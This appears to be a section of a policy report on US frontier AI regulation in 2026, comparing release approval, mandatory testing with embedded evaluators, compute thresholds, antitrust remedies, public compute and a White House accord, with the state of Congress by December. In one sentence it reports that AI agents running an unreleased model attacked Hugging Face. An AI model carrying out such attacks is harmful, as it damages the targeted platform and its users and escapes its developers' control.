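A lot depends on what happens if the agency does nothing. Under a licensing system, the model stays off the market, so an official who dislikes a company or has too much work can hold it back without giving a reason. If the agency can only block models, the developer can go ahead until the agency acts. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would create a power to block. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk".

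One compromise would be to give the agency a deadline for its review. In the United States, companies can usually complete a large merger after 30 days unless the authorities ask for more information or go to court. A similar rule for AI would give the agency time to test a model without letting it delay the release forever.

Requiring government approval to release a model moves power from a few executives to a few officials. This would help people who object to Anthropic deciding who may use Mythos, but it would also give a president a way to punish a company. Just Security reports speculation that officials targeted Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The later request to OpenAI makes this somewhat less likely, though Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

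A government that required approval only for releases would also miss what a model does inside the company. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running an unreleased model.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. Crowell & Moring says the bill's criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research and getting into secured systems without permission. Models in 2026 could already do both to some extent, so the bill's reach depends on how many criteria a model has to meet. The pause would also reduce the American lead unless China paused too.

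### Mandatory testing and embedded evaluators

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for legislation, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, sets out in detail:

1. Developers assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the model, and the government can block its release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
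3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who come from the government or from organisations it has licensed.
4. Developers wait at first perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency can lengthen the wait.
5. An agency sets safety and security requirements for each level of capability, and blocks models that reach a level without meeting them.

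The fifth principle goes beyond the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, because the agency could act before a danger was imminent. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute because it would let a developer with strong safeguards move faster than a careless one, whereas a cap would slow both equally.

Embedded evaluators would report incidents, examine how a company trains its models and check whether it follows its own safety practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. An outside tester who sees only the finished model can't do most of this. The evaluators and the agency that licensed them would gain considerable influence. If each developer hired its own evaluators, it could pick lenient ones. The agency could instead assign them and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to.

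The better a new model is at research, the more progress would be lost to the legal wait, as with Anthropic's 14-day wait. The loss would be six to nine days if the model made research 10% faster, and 60 to 90 days if it doubled the speed. Anthropic's wait doesn't bind rivals such as Google. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that his company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, Freedom Bunker reports.

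Safety advocates doubt that these rules would be strong enough. thezvi thinks companies could easily write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much, and notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework for California's law but kept a separate policy of its own. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports two other criticisms. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposals would still let AI progress speed up dramatically. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project fear that companies would continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval", because nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers.

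In the same article, Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the essay but not with Anthropic's lobbying. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was an October industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. That draft conflicts with Amodei's fifth principle. Whether Anthropic supports a stronger bill in 2027 will be better evidence of its intentions than the essay.

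### What would safety rules cost the American lead?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated in 2025 that AI safety rules would add about 1–2% to the cost of training a model. His post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considers laws that make large developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities. He estimated that two non-profits that run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year respectively, so he allowed $25 million for a developer to do the same. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion to train, so the tests would cost at most 0.1% of that.

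People at AI companies told Alexander that staff, complexity and delay would raise the cost to about 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and for technology that reports where chips are. He assumed that America had ten times as much compute as China. Under the rules, America could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times as large. The rules would shorten America's lead by about three days, according to the Institute for Progress's formula.

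Alexander considers what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten. In that case, one rule that raised costs by 10% would shorten the American lead by about two weeks, and ten such rules would shorten it by about four and a half months. He argues that chip exports matter far more. In one projection he cites, selling China advanced chips would cut the American advantage to about twofold.

However, his estimate converts delay into money, and many of the rules proposed in 2026 would mainly cause delays. The June letter alone kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, six times the three days in his estimate. Buying more chips can make up for a 2% cost, but not for a 90-day wait. So his figure is plausible for disclosure and testing, but it doesn't cover release approval or a long waiting period.

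Safety rules could also protect America's lead. Alexander points out that California's law makes developers report how they secure unreleased weights, and the same security helps keep Chinese spies out. He worries more about rules for organisations that use AI, such as a 2024 Colorado law that requires schools and hospitals to check their systems for discrimination every year. The cost of complying with such rules falls on thousands of small users, and China has its best chance of winning in adoption.

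The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, gives a much larger estimate. It claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate is of little use for judging the cost of safety rules that apply only to a few frontier developers.

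### How thresholds protect smaller firms

A safety test costs a small developer roughly as much as a large one. A bill of $25 million a year is 0.05% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but 25% for one that earns $100 million. That could keep the smaller developer out of the market.

Legislators try to prevent this with thresholds. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, according to Hot Air, and California exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from some duties. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill used the same two figures and put the heaviest duties on developers above both.

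A compute threshold can go out of date, because better methods let developers build an equally dangerous model with less compute. A revenue threshold misses a well-funded laboratory that doesn't sell anything yet. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, proposes a threshold based on annual spending on AI research in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, which would cover such a laboratory. Any fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it, for example if an extra $10 million in revenue would bring $25 million in new costs.

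Anthropic's framework would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A critic quoted by Hot Air says that sample legislation from Anthropic defines frontier models by the 10²⁵ figure, about 1% of the compute behind the latest ones. Used alone, that threshold would cover many small developers, most of which would be exempt if a final bill also included the framework's revenue or spending condition.

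### Antitrust remedies

Merger control would be the simplest way to keep several frontier developers independent. If the market consisted of three equal developers and Google bought Anthropic, the HHI would rise from 3,333 to 5,556, far above the level at which the authorities presume a merger is illegal. If Amazon bought Anthropic instead, the HHI for frontier models would barely change, because Amazon isn't one of the three. To block that deal, the authorities would have to show that Amazon could use its cloud business to harm Anthropic's rivals, which is harder than showing a rise in concentration.

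A fair-access rule would deal with this problem more directly by requiring a cloud company to offer computing power to outside developers on the same terms as to its own AI team. Equal prices wouldn't guarantee fair treatment, however. If Google raised the price of renting a chip from $4 to $6 an hour for everybody, an outside developer would lose the extra $2, while Google's AI team would pay it to another part of Google. The rule would also have to cover who gets new chips first when there aren't enough.

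Separating the cloud business from the model business would make those payments real. A cloud company with no models of its own and no stakes in developers would have little reason to favour one customer over another. But Google's AI business would lose the profits that now support it. It would then need outside investors, as Anthropic does, and might be less likely to survive a bust, which could leave fewer frontier developers than before.

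Smaller developers would gain from these remedies, as would the courts and agencies that enforce them. The American lead might shrink a little if compute were spread more evenly. By the same formula as before, if the leading developer lost a quarter of its compute to smaller rivals, its best model would be set back about six weeks. The remedies would do little directly for safety, and more rivals of similar strength could make the race closer.

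Antitrust cases are also slow. The case against the Bell System took seven years. A fair-access rule that Congress wrote in advance would probably work better than a lawsuit.

### Public compute

Governments can also buy or rent computing power and give universities and small firms time on it. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of this kind, the National AI Research Resource, in 2024. Researchers apply by proposing a project.

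No likely budget would create a new frontier developer. If Alexander is right about the cost of GPT-6, $1 billion a year would pay for 1% to 4% of one training run. But the same money would be plenty for studying existing models. Just holding Kimi K3.1 Pro in memory takes about 40 Nvidia H200 chips, which many university departments can't afford. Researchers with access to such a cluster could look for hidden faults without asking a developer's permission, and start-ups could adapt open models for their own customers.

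The agency that awards the computing time would gain some power over which research gets done. If the government rented the machines from Amazon or Microsoft, part of the money would go to the companies whose dominance the programme was supposed to reduce. The programme would barely affect the American lead, because the leading developers spend far more on compute than it would.

### The White House accord

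On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would appoint someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that the accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

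An accord like this is quick to make. The companies could sign it within weeks of Amodei's first essay on pacing, whereas Congress was still rewriting its bills in December. Amodei welcomed the accord because it recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. But InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he also thinks one company breaking its promises is enough to endanger the public.

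A company that breaks the accord risks bad publicity and the president's anger. The president's anger may be a considerable risk, since his administration has already used an export letter against one developer. But a president can ignore violations by companies he likes, and the public has no way to make him act. The accord therefore gives power to the president and lets the companies keep most of theirs. It also gives smaller developers no say in standards that may later become law.

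### The five instruments compared

| Instrument | Who gains power | Concentration | Safety | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release approval | the agency and the president | may rise if small firms need approval too | reduces misuse, but must cover internal use | shrinks in released models by the length of the wait |
| Testing and embedded evaluators | evaluators and the agency that licenses them | little change with good thresholds | probably the largest gain, if access is real | days for tests, possibly months for a waiting period |
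| Antitrust remedies | smaller developers, courts and agencies | falls, but slowly | little direct gain, and perhaps a closer race | may shrink by some weeks |
| Public compute | universities and the agency that awards time | little change at the frontier | more independent research | hardly changes |
| Voluntary accord | the president and the signatories | little change | depends on the companies' goodwill | hardly changes |

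Testing and antitrust remedies work well together because testing deals with dangerous models and antitrust remedies deal with the companies' hold over the market. A government that relied only on testing might end up with three well-supervised companies that nobody could challenge.

### What had Congress done by December 2026?

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December. The FRONTIER Act had advanced furthest among the bills that resemble Amodei's principles. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to undergo independent audits and report incidents.

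The main dispute was about state laws. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would allow stronger state laws. It would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

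In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, argues that differing state rules burden small businesses most. This is a fair point about rules that apply to every business, but the frontier laws mostly exempt small developers. There are also fewer laws than critics sometimes suggest. CCIA itself counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts that a federal law may override state safety rules, but only if it is at least as strong as the company's own framework.

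Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. A veto is quite possible, since the White House told Utah's legislators in February that it was "categorically opposed" to their bill.

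States may therefore act first. The Utah bill's author, Republican Doug Fiefia, has since won a state senate seat and plans to bring the bill back in 2027.
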